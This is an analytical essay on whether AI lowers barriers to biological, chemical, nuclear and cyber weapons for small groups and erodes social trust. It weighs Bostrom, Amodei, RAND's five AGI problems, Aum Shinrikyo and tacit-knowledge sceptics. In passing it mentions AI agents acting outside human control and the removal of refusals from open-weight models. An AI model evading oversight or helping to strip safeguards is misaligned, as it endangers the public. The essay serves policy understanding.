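# Could AI democratise weapons of mass destruction and erode social cohesion, and what would that mean for security?

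## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) "democratises" weapons of mass destruction by letting a small group, or even one person, obtain weapons that once took a government or a rare expert to make, and that it erodes social cohesion by weakening the trust that holds a society together. Security planners consider the two together because easier access to weapons would make a very destructive attack more likely, and a distrustful public would be harder to protect and slower to recover.

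Both parts of the claim appear in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from 37 countries, but the panel is more confident about one than the other. It describes a "gradual erosion of information integrity" as already under way and says this can weaken public trust and social cohesion. It presents malicious use by "novice private actors", in biotechnology and other fields, as something that may happen in the future.

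Either part of the claim can be true without the other. Someone could make a poison with a chatbot's help in a country whose citizens trust their courts and newspapers, and fabricated news could divide a country even if plutonium stayed as hard to get as ever. The causes also differ. In *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse means deliberately using a technology for a harmful purpose its makers did not intend, and structural risks are unintended effects on society at large. Making a weapon with AI is misuse. Loss of trust can also result from misuse, such as an influence operation (an organised and usually concealed effort to change what a public believes or does). But it can happen without anyone intending harm, as easily produced AI text and images fill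 the places where people look for information, and stopping every would-be attacker would not prevent that.

### Which weapons count

The standard definition of weapons of mass destruction dates from 1948, when a United Nations commission listed "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons" and any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990) gives the wording. Governments have not kept to it. Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction" (Revised)*, identified more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing. In December 2025 the Trump administration gave the label to illicit fentanyl, as Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* recounts. Most of the argument about AI concerns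 the four older categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

What has kept these weapons rare differs from one to the next, and the difference matters because AI can supply knowledge but not uranium. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, spent a year putting the question to specialists in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, through interviews, a survey and a workshop. Their account of the barriers, with radiological weapons added, comes to roughly this:

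| Weapon | Materials | Facilities | Knowledge | Risk to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, under tight control | Vast, costly infrastructure | Deep engineering skill and hands-on experience | Discovery long before a weapon exists |
| Radiological | Radioactive sources, under licence but in wide civilian use | Modest | Modest | Radiation injury to whoever handles a strong source |
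| Biological | Dangerous pathogens, under control | Much overlap with ordinary biotechnology | Practical skill with living organisms | Infection, and effects nobody can steer |
| Chemical | Precursor chemicals, hard to get in quantity | Industrial equipment | Practical skill in production and handling | Accidental poisoning, and detection |

The scarce ingredient in nuclear weapons is fissile material. AI cannot produce it, so even perfect blueprints would bring a terrorist group little closer to a bomb. With biological weapons, by contrast, much of the equipment is also used in medicine and agriculture, and a lack of know-how is a large part of what has held attackers back. One of the physical checkpoints is DNA synthesis screening, in which makers of custom DNA check what a customer orders and who the customer is. Chemical weapons fall between the two. Bajema and Zarka note that existing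 methods for many traditional agents already work, so an attacker has little reason to innovate but still faces considerable difficulty with supplies and safety.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive substances without a nuclear explosion. A 1985 United Nations disarmament yearbook recorded none known to exist, and lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason. Specialists generally expect such weapons to cause contamination and panic more than mass death, so they are a poor choice for anyone who wants to kill large numbers of people.

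In 2025, most of Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that AI had not fundamentally changed the risk from less skilled groups. Their judgement was informed, but there are very few historical cases to check it against, and AI models have improved a good deal since.

Whether cyber weapons belong on the list is disputed. The 1948 clause on future weapons leaves room for them, and *Defining a Class of Cyber Weapons as WMD* (Hatch, 2018) examined the case for including the most destructive ones because of the physical damage they could do. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) instead bases its argument on their use for coercion. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Krishnan argues that such a model could let almost anyone make threats that only strong governments could make before, but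 grants that no software exploit has killed on a nuclear scale.

The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction, a US defence research centre, has argued against adding cyber weapons for much the same reason. It argues that their lethality remains largely unproved and that a list that included them would be very hard to limit. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, sustained effects that theorists expected, partly because attackers could not predict what their operations would do. On that record, cyber weapons look more like tools of disruption that might become lethal than a fifth category of weapons of mass destruction.

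They still belong in the discussion because software needs no uranium or live culture, so an attacker can do more with knowledge alone than in any other field. They also illustrate the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders at equal effort. Krishnan points out that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Anthropic expects defenders to gain as much as attackers in the long run.

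### More people able to act

In this claim, "democratise" means that more people become able to do something, without the word's usual suggestion that this is good or that they are entitled to do it. Brookings' *Democratizing harm* uses the word for a lower barrier to entry to AI-enabled drone attacks, cyberattacks and online information operations, which a few years earlier only well-resourced states and the groups they backed could mount. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* makes the point about skill, that AI lets less-trained people do things that used to need an expert.

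Easy access to AI does not by itself give a person easy access to whatever the AI might help to build, including weapons, though the two are easily confused. Brookings (2021) contrasted AI, some of which is free to copy and adapt, with nuclear technology, which powerful states have had every reason to guard. That contrast is sound, but it applies to access to AI itself, not to weapons built with its help.

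The people in question are non-state actors. The Security Council, as quoted in the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This is deliberately wider than "terrorist" and also covers a smuggler or a rogue scientist.

Such actors trouble security planners because deterrence works poorly against them. A government deters a rival by threatening to punish an attack so severely that the rival would lose more than it could gain. For the threat to work, the government must be able to identify the attacker, and the attacker must have something the government can hit, such as cities or an army, and mind losing it. A hostile state usually meets these conditions, but a lone attacker may stay anonymous, own nothing worth bombing and plan to die in the attempt. If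 the weapon is an infectious disease, it may take weeks before anyone knows there was an attack.

Cyber policy has the same weakness. On Krishnan's account, the US doctrine of "persistent engagement" assumes that rival states restrain each other by breaking into each other's networks, but an amateur with a capable model has no network worth breaking into. Some writers add that AI removes a link between skill and restraint, because it reduces the need for the years of training that used to filter out most of the people who wanted to kill at random.

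Deterrence still has some effect. A group that holds territory or depends on donors or a friendly government has something to lose, and a supplier may fear prison even where the attacker does not. Planners cannot count on this, so they rely more on making attacks hard to carry out and on resilience, a society's ability to limit the damage from an attack and recover from it. Resolution 1540 is meant to make attacks harder. It requires states to bar non-state actors from proliferation, and a government, unlike a terrorist cell, has to answer to other governments.

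### What it would mean for AI to help

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to write down. For example, a good croissant recipe gives every quantity, temperature and fold, but many first attempts still leak butter in the oven. The baker has to feel when the butter is firm enough to hold its shape and soft enough to roll, and a recipe cannot convey that feeling.

Suppose forty novices, people with little or no training in baking, each get a day in a kitchen to make croissants. All of them have cookbooks and the internet, and twenty also have a chatbot. Five of the people without the chatbot make croissants a bakery could sell, and eight of the people with it do. The gap of 15 percentage points is the chatbot's uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have. With so few bakers, luck could easily account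 for a gap that size. A model could score full marks in a written exam on pastry and still not help anyone bake better croissants, which is why researchers have gone on to run laboratory trials with people. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to the less skilled, and "raising the ceiling" for when AI extends what experts can do.

Marginal risk applies the same reasoning to a new model. It is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. If last year's free chatbot also got eight novices to a saleable croissant, this year's adds nothing, however helpful it is. This is a fair way to judge a single release, but it can mislead over a series of releases because the baseline keeps rising. Ten models that each add one success in twenty will together add ten in twenty, even though none of them looked important when it came out.

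One of the main disagreements about weapons is how far AI can replace tacit knowledge. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can put some expert insight into words and suggest fixes when something goes wrong. They deny that it can replace dexterity or the judgement that comes from repeated failure, though they allow that robotics might change this.

In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards, the measures developers use to try to stop misuse, such as trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), they did so because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such inconclusive test results are compatible with large uplift and with none.

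### Which AI

Most people know AI as a chatbot, which answers questions on almost any subject and leaves the user to act on the answers. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks these systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. With agents, uplift depends less on how well the AI explains a job than on how much of the job it does, which for now is mostly the part done on a computer.

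Specialised biology models work on proteins and genes. The best known, AlphaFold, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. Such a tool can give a trained biologist designs that would otherwise take much longer to find, but it will not guide a beginner through laboratory work. Chatbots therefore mainly affect what novices can do, while biology models mainly affect what experts can do. That would change if an AI agent could operate a biology model for a novice.

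According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on Bengio and colleagues' findings, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Of the highest-performing tools, 23% were rated as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open-source. These ratings do not measure what anyone has managed to do with the tools.

Openness also matters for chatbots and agents. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can refuse or monitor users' requests and shut accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside researchers can study it, and hospitals can run it without sending patient records elsewhere. But users can also remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Policy Horizons Canada (2025),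 the Canadian government's foresight office, warned on these grounds that open-source AI could give hostile non-state actors new tools. Only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most powerful models, so governments have few companies to deal with, but they lose that advantage for any model whose weights are published.

### Social cohesion

Social cohesion means trust among people and in shared institutions, with a willingness to cooperate across groups. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they measure it indirectly. In surveys, they ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful, and how much confidence respondents have in courts, parliament, the press or scientists. To gauge hostility between political groups, they ask people to rate their own party and the opposing one on a scale from cold to warm, and track the gap. Other researchers study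 behaviour, such as volunteering, paying taxes, or contributing to a common pot in an experiment when participants would earn more by keeping their money.

These measures need not move together, since people can trust their neighbours and despise their parliament. A fall in trust can also be sensible, as when a viewer learns to doubt sensational videos. Brookings' *Cascading chaos* warns that a flood of disinformation could lead people to doubt everything and no longer know what to believe, although a working society needs some trust.

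Cohesion is also different from agreement on policy. Two parties can fight over taxes and immigration for decades while the losers of each election still hand over office, and people in a dictatorship may have near-unanimous opinions yet be afraid to talk to their neighbours. An experiment in which a chatbot changes someone's view of a tax therefore demonstrates persuasion. To show damage to cohesion, a researcher would have to find that the change in view made people trust each other less or cooperate less.

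The Slovak election of 2023 illustrates the difference. Days before the vote, an AI-generated recording spread online in which the pro-European candidate appeared to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate denied that it was genuine and lost the election. Boulanin and colleagues note that it is still debated whether the clip decided the result. Its effect on cohesion is a separate question, which depends on whether the clip left Slovaks less willing to believe a real recording or to accept that the other side had won fairly.

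## The case that AI puts mass-casualty weapons within reach of small groups

Very few people have ever been able to kill on the scale of a war, and most of them worked for governments, which usually had reasons to hold back. Those who think AI endangers this arrangement argue that there have always been some people who would kill as many strangers as they could, that a lack of skill has limited most of them, and that AI offers that skill without years of training.

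### From Bill Joy to "lethal empowerment"

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the argument in his magazine essay "Why the future doesn't need us". The Register (2000) reported that Joy mainly feared that products of genetics, nanotechnology or robotics might copy themselves out of control and cause destruction. He thought these fields were more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons because they did not need large facilities or rare raw materials. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", in a passage that Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* quotes. Joy believed scientists had begun their Pugwash conferences on arms control, in 1957, about 15 years too late, and he feared they were starting late again.

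Nobody has used any of the three technologies to kill on that scale since, which could mean that Joy was wrong or only that he was early. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a way to think about such a danger before it appears. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck more than care.

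Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a little glass had been enough. A government could close its physics departments, but scientists abroad would rediscover the secret. It could ban glass, but broken pieces would still be everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities. On this account, the difficulty of enriching uranium has protected people at least as much as any policy.

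Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Some people belong to an "apocalyptic residual", the few who would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer badly for it.

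A weapon that is harder to make than one built from a battery and some glass can still be a black ball if it is destructive enough. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much worse, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, only one team would need to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. AI could create a vulnerability by letting less skilled teams make a weapon that experts can already make.

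Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis describes a problem, and a reader can accept it without accepting the far-reaching surveillance he discusses as a remedy.

His examples are mostly imaginary. In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin looked for a historical pattern. She separates "closed" technological revolutions, in which states and elites keep a new capability to themselves, from "open" ones, in which anyone can buy, alter and repurpose it. Nuclear weapons belong to the first kind and dynamite to the second. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for mining and construction. Between then and 1934, attackers used it in a wave of bombings in 52 countries, and Cronin's data show that attacks became more frequent as the price fell. The Soviet Union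 initially kept the Kalashnikov rifle secret but later supplied it to allies and proxies around the world, and Cronin links its spread to insurgents succeeding more often after 1945. She calls this pattern "lethal empowerment".

This is good evidence that violent groups take up tools that are cheap, simple and easy to carry. It is weaker evidence about mass killing, because rifles and dynamite cannot start an epidemic. Attacks rose as prices fell, but that does not prove that one caused the other. Among the traits that help a technology spread to such groups, Cronin includes that it is usually not the newest, a point that people who follow AI could easily miss. This suggests watching last year's downloadable models as closely as the most advanced ones.

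Biological weapons have so far been more like a closed technology, largely because few people have the know-how. If AI can supply that know-how, biological weapons could move into Cronin's open category.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made that case in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). He quotes Joy at length and takes the title of his section on weapons from Joy's warning of a "surprising and terrible empowerment" of extreme individuals. Amodei sees the results of Anthropic's own safety tests, which outsiders mostly don't see. But he also runs a company that sells AI and presents itself as the careful developer, so his estimates need checking against other people's.

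He starts from the claim that large-scale killing takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. As long as only a few highly trained people have the ability, the danger from individuals stays fairly low.

Amodei argues that motive and ability seldom occur in the same person and may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a resourceful molecular biologist with a doctorate, a stable and disciplined personality, and a promising career to lose. Such a person has little reason to commit mass murder. There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins appears to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people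 with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But none of them used a contagious agent. Aum tried and failed to produce Ebola under Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University.

Many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against this premise. Amodei replies that we should expect this if attacks are hard, because only able people will succeed, however many less able people also want to kill. The reply is sound for attacks that need a lot of skill. It does less to explain why educated people carry out simple attacks, and such cases are a problem for any claim that education and murderous intent rarely go together.

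If AI lets anyone rent an expert adviser, a loner who lacks skill and discipline can have a virologist's ability, which breaks down the old separation between those who want to kill and those who can. In its full form, this premise is about "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. But he also writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements indicated that its existing models might be giving substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". He thought that models without safeguards were nearing the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, though not one in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

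Amodei is less concerned about a model that reveals a dangerous fact than about one that helps a person work through repeated failures. He compares this to technical support that lasts for weeks or months, in which a patient expert asks what went wrong, suggests a fix and waits while the customer tries again. He is therefore not much impressed when someone tricks a chatbot into printing the genome of a virus, since genomes are freely available anyway. Anthropic aims its filters at the long, interactive kind of assistance. The premise is that an adviser who responds to each failure can replace at least some of the tacit knowledge, normally gained through practice, that is needed to follow a written protocol.

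The last premise is that biology is the worst case. A contagious agent spreads by itself after release, while defenders must detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, much of the harm happens before they can respond. Criminals and states already use AI for cyberattacks, but Amodei is less worried about these because they are much less likely to kill people and because defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

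Contagion also matters because it removes much of the need to produce and deliver an agent on an industrial scale, a point the political scientist James Fearon raises in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Learning to make a chemical or biological agent may not have been the main obstacle for terrorists, since industrial-scale production and delivery are also difficult and are easier for the authorities to notice. If an agent passes from person to person, a small quantity could be enough. The case that small groups could kill large numbers of people is therefore much stronger for contagious diseases than for sarin or anthrax.

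Amodei argues that across millions of people and a few years, the risk of a major attack becomes serious, with deaths possibly in the millions. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. He also worries that AI will let existing experts do greater harm. Participants in an expert workshop that the Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes raised both concerns, associating chatbots with wider access to weapons and specialised biology tools with greater harm by experts.

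Amodei has held this position as the models have improved. In June 2026, The Free Press Journal quoted him as saying that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks from models such as Claude Mythos Preview. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he added that whether anyone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. His argument is therefore about what capable models would help attackers do without those safeguards.

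### The argument in national security

Governments had heard versions of this argument well before Amodei's essay appeared. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a US research organisation, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a paper on the threats that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might create. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre presented the paper's conclusions to a US Senate subcommittee the following month, in testimony with the same title (Mitre, 2025).

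AGI might create five security problems. First, it might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyber capability so good that the first country to have it could stop a rival from retaliating. Second, it might shift the global balance of power more broadly, in favour of the states that adopt it best. Third, it might empower non-experts. Fourth, AI systems might come to act as independent agents outside human control. Fifth, the race to build AGI might itself make the world less stable.

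Mitre compares AI that helps non-experts to a "malicious mentor" that explains the specific steps towards a dangerous weapon and puts them in context. This is similar to Amodei's comparison with technical support, but Mitre is more cautious. He told the senators that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one. However, he argued that the gap is narrowing, because progress in related fields is making the practical work easier and AI agents are becoming able to do some of the tasks themselves.

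Mitre stressed in a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that a remedy for one of the five problems can make another worse, so it is useful to list them together. For instance, a government that hurries to build AGI before its rivals do may leave its companies less time to make sure their models will not help a terrorist.

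Fearon agrees, even though he rejects much of the alarm about AGI. He argues that AGI will not remove the protection nuclear weapons give the states that own them, and he doubts that it will produce decisive wonder weapons. But he expects its larger effect on physical security to come from giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction. If AGI let people everywhere make and release deadly, highly infectious germs, he writes, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He is slightly less worried about states, because deterrence and arms control can restrain them and a government that spreads a disease may infect its own population.

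### The falling price of expertise

The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* adds an economic argument, which it calls "proliferation by default". AI could help people design cheaper and more lethal weapons, and the price of that AI keeps falling. A small group would later be able to afford a capability that only a large company can afford at first, without anyone having decided to share it. The model would not have to be built for weapons work, because the skills that make it useful to medical researchers or software testers overlap with the ones an attacker needs. Anyone who stole the model or downloaded its published weights would get those skills too.

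How much cheaper AI could make a weapon depends on how much of its cost is expertise. In a hypothetical example, two weapons each cost 100 units to make. Expertise accounts for 90 units of the first and 10 of the second, and materials and equipment make up the rest. If AI cuts the price of expertise by 90%, the first weapon's cost falls to 19 units and the second's only to 91. *AI and Cheap Weapons* places biological, chemical and cyber weapons closer to the first case and nuclear weapons in the second, because advice cannot remove the cost of enrichment and heavy manufacturing.

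The essay's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with plenty of money and determination. The essay attributes the cult's failures with biological weapons to a poor understanding of what it was working with, and argues that technical help would have made its weapons far more lethal. This is a plausible reading of one case, but it assumes that advice could have fixed what went wrong, which is the point sceptics dispute.

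The example of the two weapons also implies that once expertise is easy to obtain, nearly all of the remaining difficulty lies in acquiring materials and equipment and not getting caught. Further progress in AI would then make less difference, and controls on physical supplies would matter more.

### What the size of the risk depends on

Another set of invented numbers shows how the parts of the argument combine. Suppose that 1,000 people, about one in every 8 million, would try to carry out a mass-casualty attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any one year. Over ten years there are 10,000 chances for someone to succeed. The probability that all of them fail is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%, so the probability that at least one attack succeeds is about 10%.

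Now let AI triple each person's chance, in line with the upper end of Amodei's estimate. The ten-year probability rises to about 26%. But if each person's starting chance is 100 times lower, the same tripling has a much smaller effect:

| Each person's yearly chance without AI | Attack within ten years without AI | With AI that triples each chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 26% | About 16 percentage points |
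| 1 in 10 million | About 0.1% | About 0.3% | About 0.2 percentage points |

The baseline therefore matters as much as the multiplier. A finding that AI triples the chance of success is alarming in the first row and much less so in the second, and we can't learn which row we are in from an experiment that measures only the tripling. Even in the second row, if an attack would kill 5 million people, an extra 0.2 percentage points means 10,000 more expected deaths over the decade. This is why people who take the danger seriously can, and often do, accept that an attack is unlikely.

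While attempts are few and unlikely to succeed, ten times as many attempts would raise the risk of a successful attack about as much as making each one ten times more likely to work. Amodei's argument implies that AI could increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success, because people who would never have started might try once the task looked manageable.

The example also helps explain why he cares so much about AI helping with the whole process. Suppose an attack has five stages and an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 100,000, as in the first row. If AI doubles the chance at one stage, the overall chance doubles, but if it doubles the chance at every stage, the overall chance rises 32-fold and the ten-year probability of an attack goes from about 10% to about 96%. If almost everyone fails at one stage and AI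 cannot help with it, the overall chance stays low however good the advice is on the other four.

Real attempts would affect one another, but this arithmetic treats them as independent. Bostrom expects the first successful attack to give other people the idea, while governments would presumably tighten security after it. The calculation is therefore a guide only to the chance of a first attack.

### Which premises can be tested

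The claim about AI's help is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how much AI improves novices' performance on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. If Amodei is right about patient help, novices with AI should have the largest advantage over those without it when they have weeks to work and can ask the AI what to do after a failure, and only a small one when they just have to look up facts.

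Researchers can also check whether people with the motive for such attacks rarely have the ability, but they would need to study failed plots and people the police stopped early as well as successful attackers, since those who succeed are the ones who had the ability. The claim that defence is slow in biology depends on facts such as how long authorities take to notice a new disease and how fast they can produce a vaccine. Those facts can change, and Amodei allows that better technology might one day favour the defenders. The price of running a model of a given ability is simple to track, but it is harder to find out whether the other costs of a weapon are as small as *AI and Cheap Weapons* assumes.

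The economist Robin Hanson suggested a broader test in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post responding to Bostrom. If technology is making small groups more dangerous, the damage they do with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking ought to be growing, but Hanson had not yet seen data showing such growth for any of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says the trend is already visible. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, who worries about a sudden discovery that earlier data would give no sign of. That also makes his hypothesis as a whole very hard to test, since no number of safe discoveries can rule out a catastrophic one later.

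The baseline is the hardest quantity to estimate. If the true risk of a mass-casualty biological attack by a non-state actor were 1% a year, there would still be about a 74% chance of seeing no attack in 30 years. If the risk were 100 times lower, the chance would be about 99.7%. Thirty years without an attack would therefore favour the lower figure only slightly, so the historical record cannot show which row of the table is closer to the truth. Estimates of the baseline have to rely on how hard the weapons are to make and how many people would really try.

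## The case that such weapons stay hard to make and few would use them

Sceptics think AI changes the danger much less than Amodei fears, because mass-casualty weapons are very hard to make and unattractive to most attackers. They also doubt that a chatbot adds much to what was already on the internet, and they expect AI to help defenders too. Some of these objections have been answered much better than others.

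### Skill, teamwork and scale

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). The Soviet biological programme lasted about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion. The American one lasted 27 years, cost about $700 million and produced a small arsenal of bombs filled with half a dozen agents. She concludes that these programmes could buy materials and equipment fairly easily but struggled to use them. Living organisms change, die and become contaminated, and the people who could manage them had learned how through hands-on laboratory work.

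Her most striking example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory had professional staff and government backing, but it still took five years to produce the weapon, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The staff couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and they then needed three more years to adapt the process to the site.

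She argues that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down. A person's skill may include habits they haven't noticed themselves. A team also has communal knowledge, which no single member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Making a weapon involves several stages that need different specialists, and a mistake at one stage can ruin the work of the others. Secrecy makes this harder, because people hiding from the police can't freely recruit or ask for advice.

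Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the warning about AI repeats earlier ones. Since the 1980s, analysts have said that a series of new tools, including DNA synthesis and the gene-editing method CRISPR, would let untrained people make biological weapons. She responds to the claim that AI can troubleshoot by arguing that a novice can't tell good advice from bad, and that even perfect advice is only text. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera likewise traces laboratory skill to hands-on mentorship.

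Among non-state groups, the cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test of her argument. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive yet uncovered in any such group. By 1995, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was spending millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It had turned to mass killing after an expensive campaign in the 1990 parliamentary election won it hardly any votes.

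Aum first tried to make botulinum toxin. A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed cult members and estimated that the cult produced about 450 tonnes of liquid. The cult sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, and apparently nobody fell ill. One member slipped into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning. Later the cult sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack.

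Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either microbe, and would have failed at a later stage if it had. The cult was also poorly organised. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), leaders exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. When the police arrested three of them over a land fraud in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities.

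The same cult succeeded with a chemical weapon, killing about 20 people in sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995. Danzig attributed the difference to the fact that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo, the virologist who led Aum's biological work, had little experience with bacteria.

Aum's failure does not prove that the next group would fail. Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. A group that can't work out what it is doing wrong also seems like the kind that would benefit most from Amodei's patient technical adviser, although in Aum's case the adviser would have had to rely on reports from people who lied about their results.

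Bleek counts only one comparable case, the anthrax letters that someone posted to American journalists and senators in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory for more than 20 years, acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the case counts against the view that this work needs a team. But Ivins already had the training, the microbe and the laboratory, which Aum lacked.

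Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that sceptics overstate this obstacle. They object that the term covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. By their estimate, a beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They agree that expert judgement is a real barrier but say the simplest route to causing harm doesn't require it. They cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year as evidence that beginners can learn the basics. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons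 Risk*, also warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

This is a good answer to the Stepnogorsk example, because the factory had to make a military weapon in bulk, which someone trying to start an epidemic would not need to do. The claim about the simplest route is harder to judge, since no responsible person would publish the details. The competition is also a weak comparison, because its entrants don't have to hide their work.

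The reply also complicates the case for worrying about AI, because if a beginner can learn basic laboratory skills in a few weeks anyway, AI adds little at that stage. It would have to help mainly with decisions, such as which method to use or what to change after a failure. Better models may matter there, because Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad AI advice, as well as a lack of manual skill, had held novices back in a 2025 trial.

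### What was already on the internet

Chatbots learned much of what they know about biology from published text, so a sceptic can argue that they add little risk. The fear of dangerous information online is also older than chatbots. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts the episode. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, complains that headlines about AI make sophisticated biological weapons sound available to anyone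 with bad intentions.

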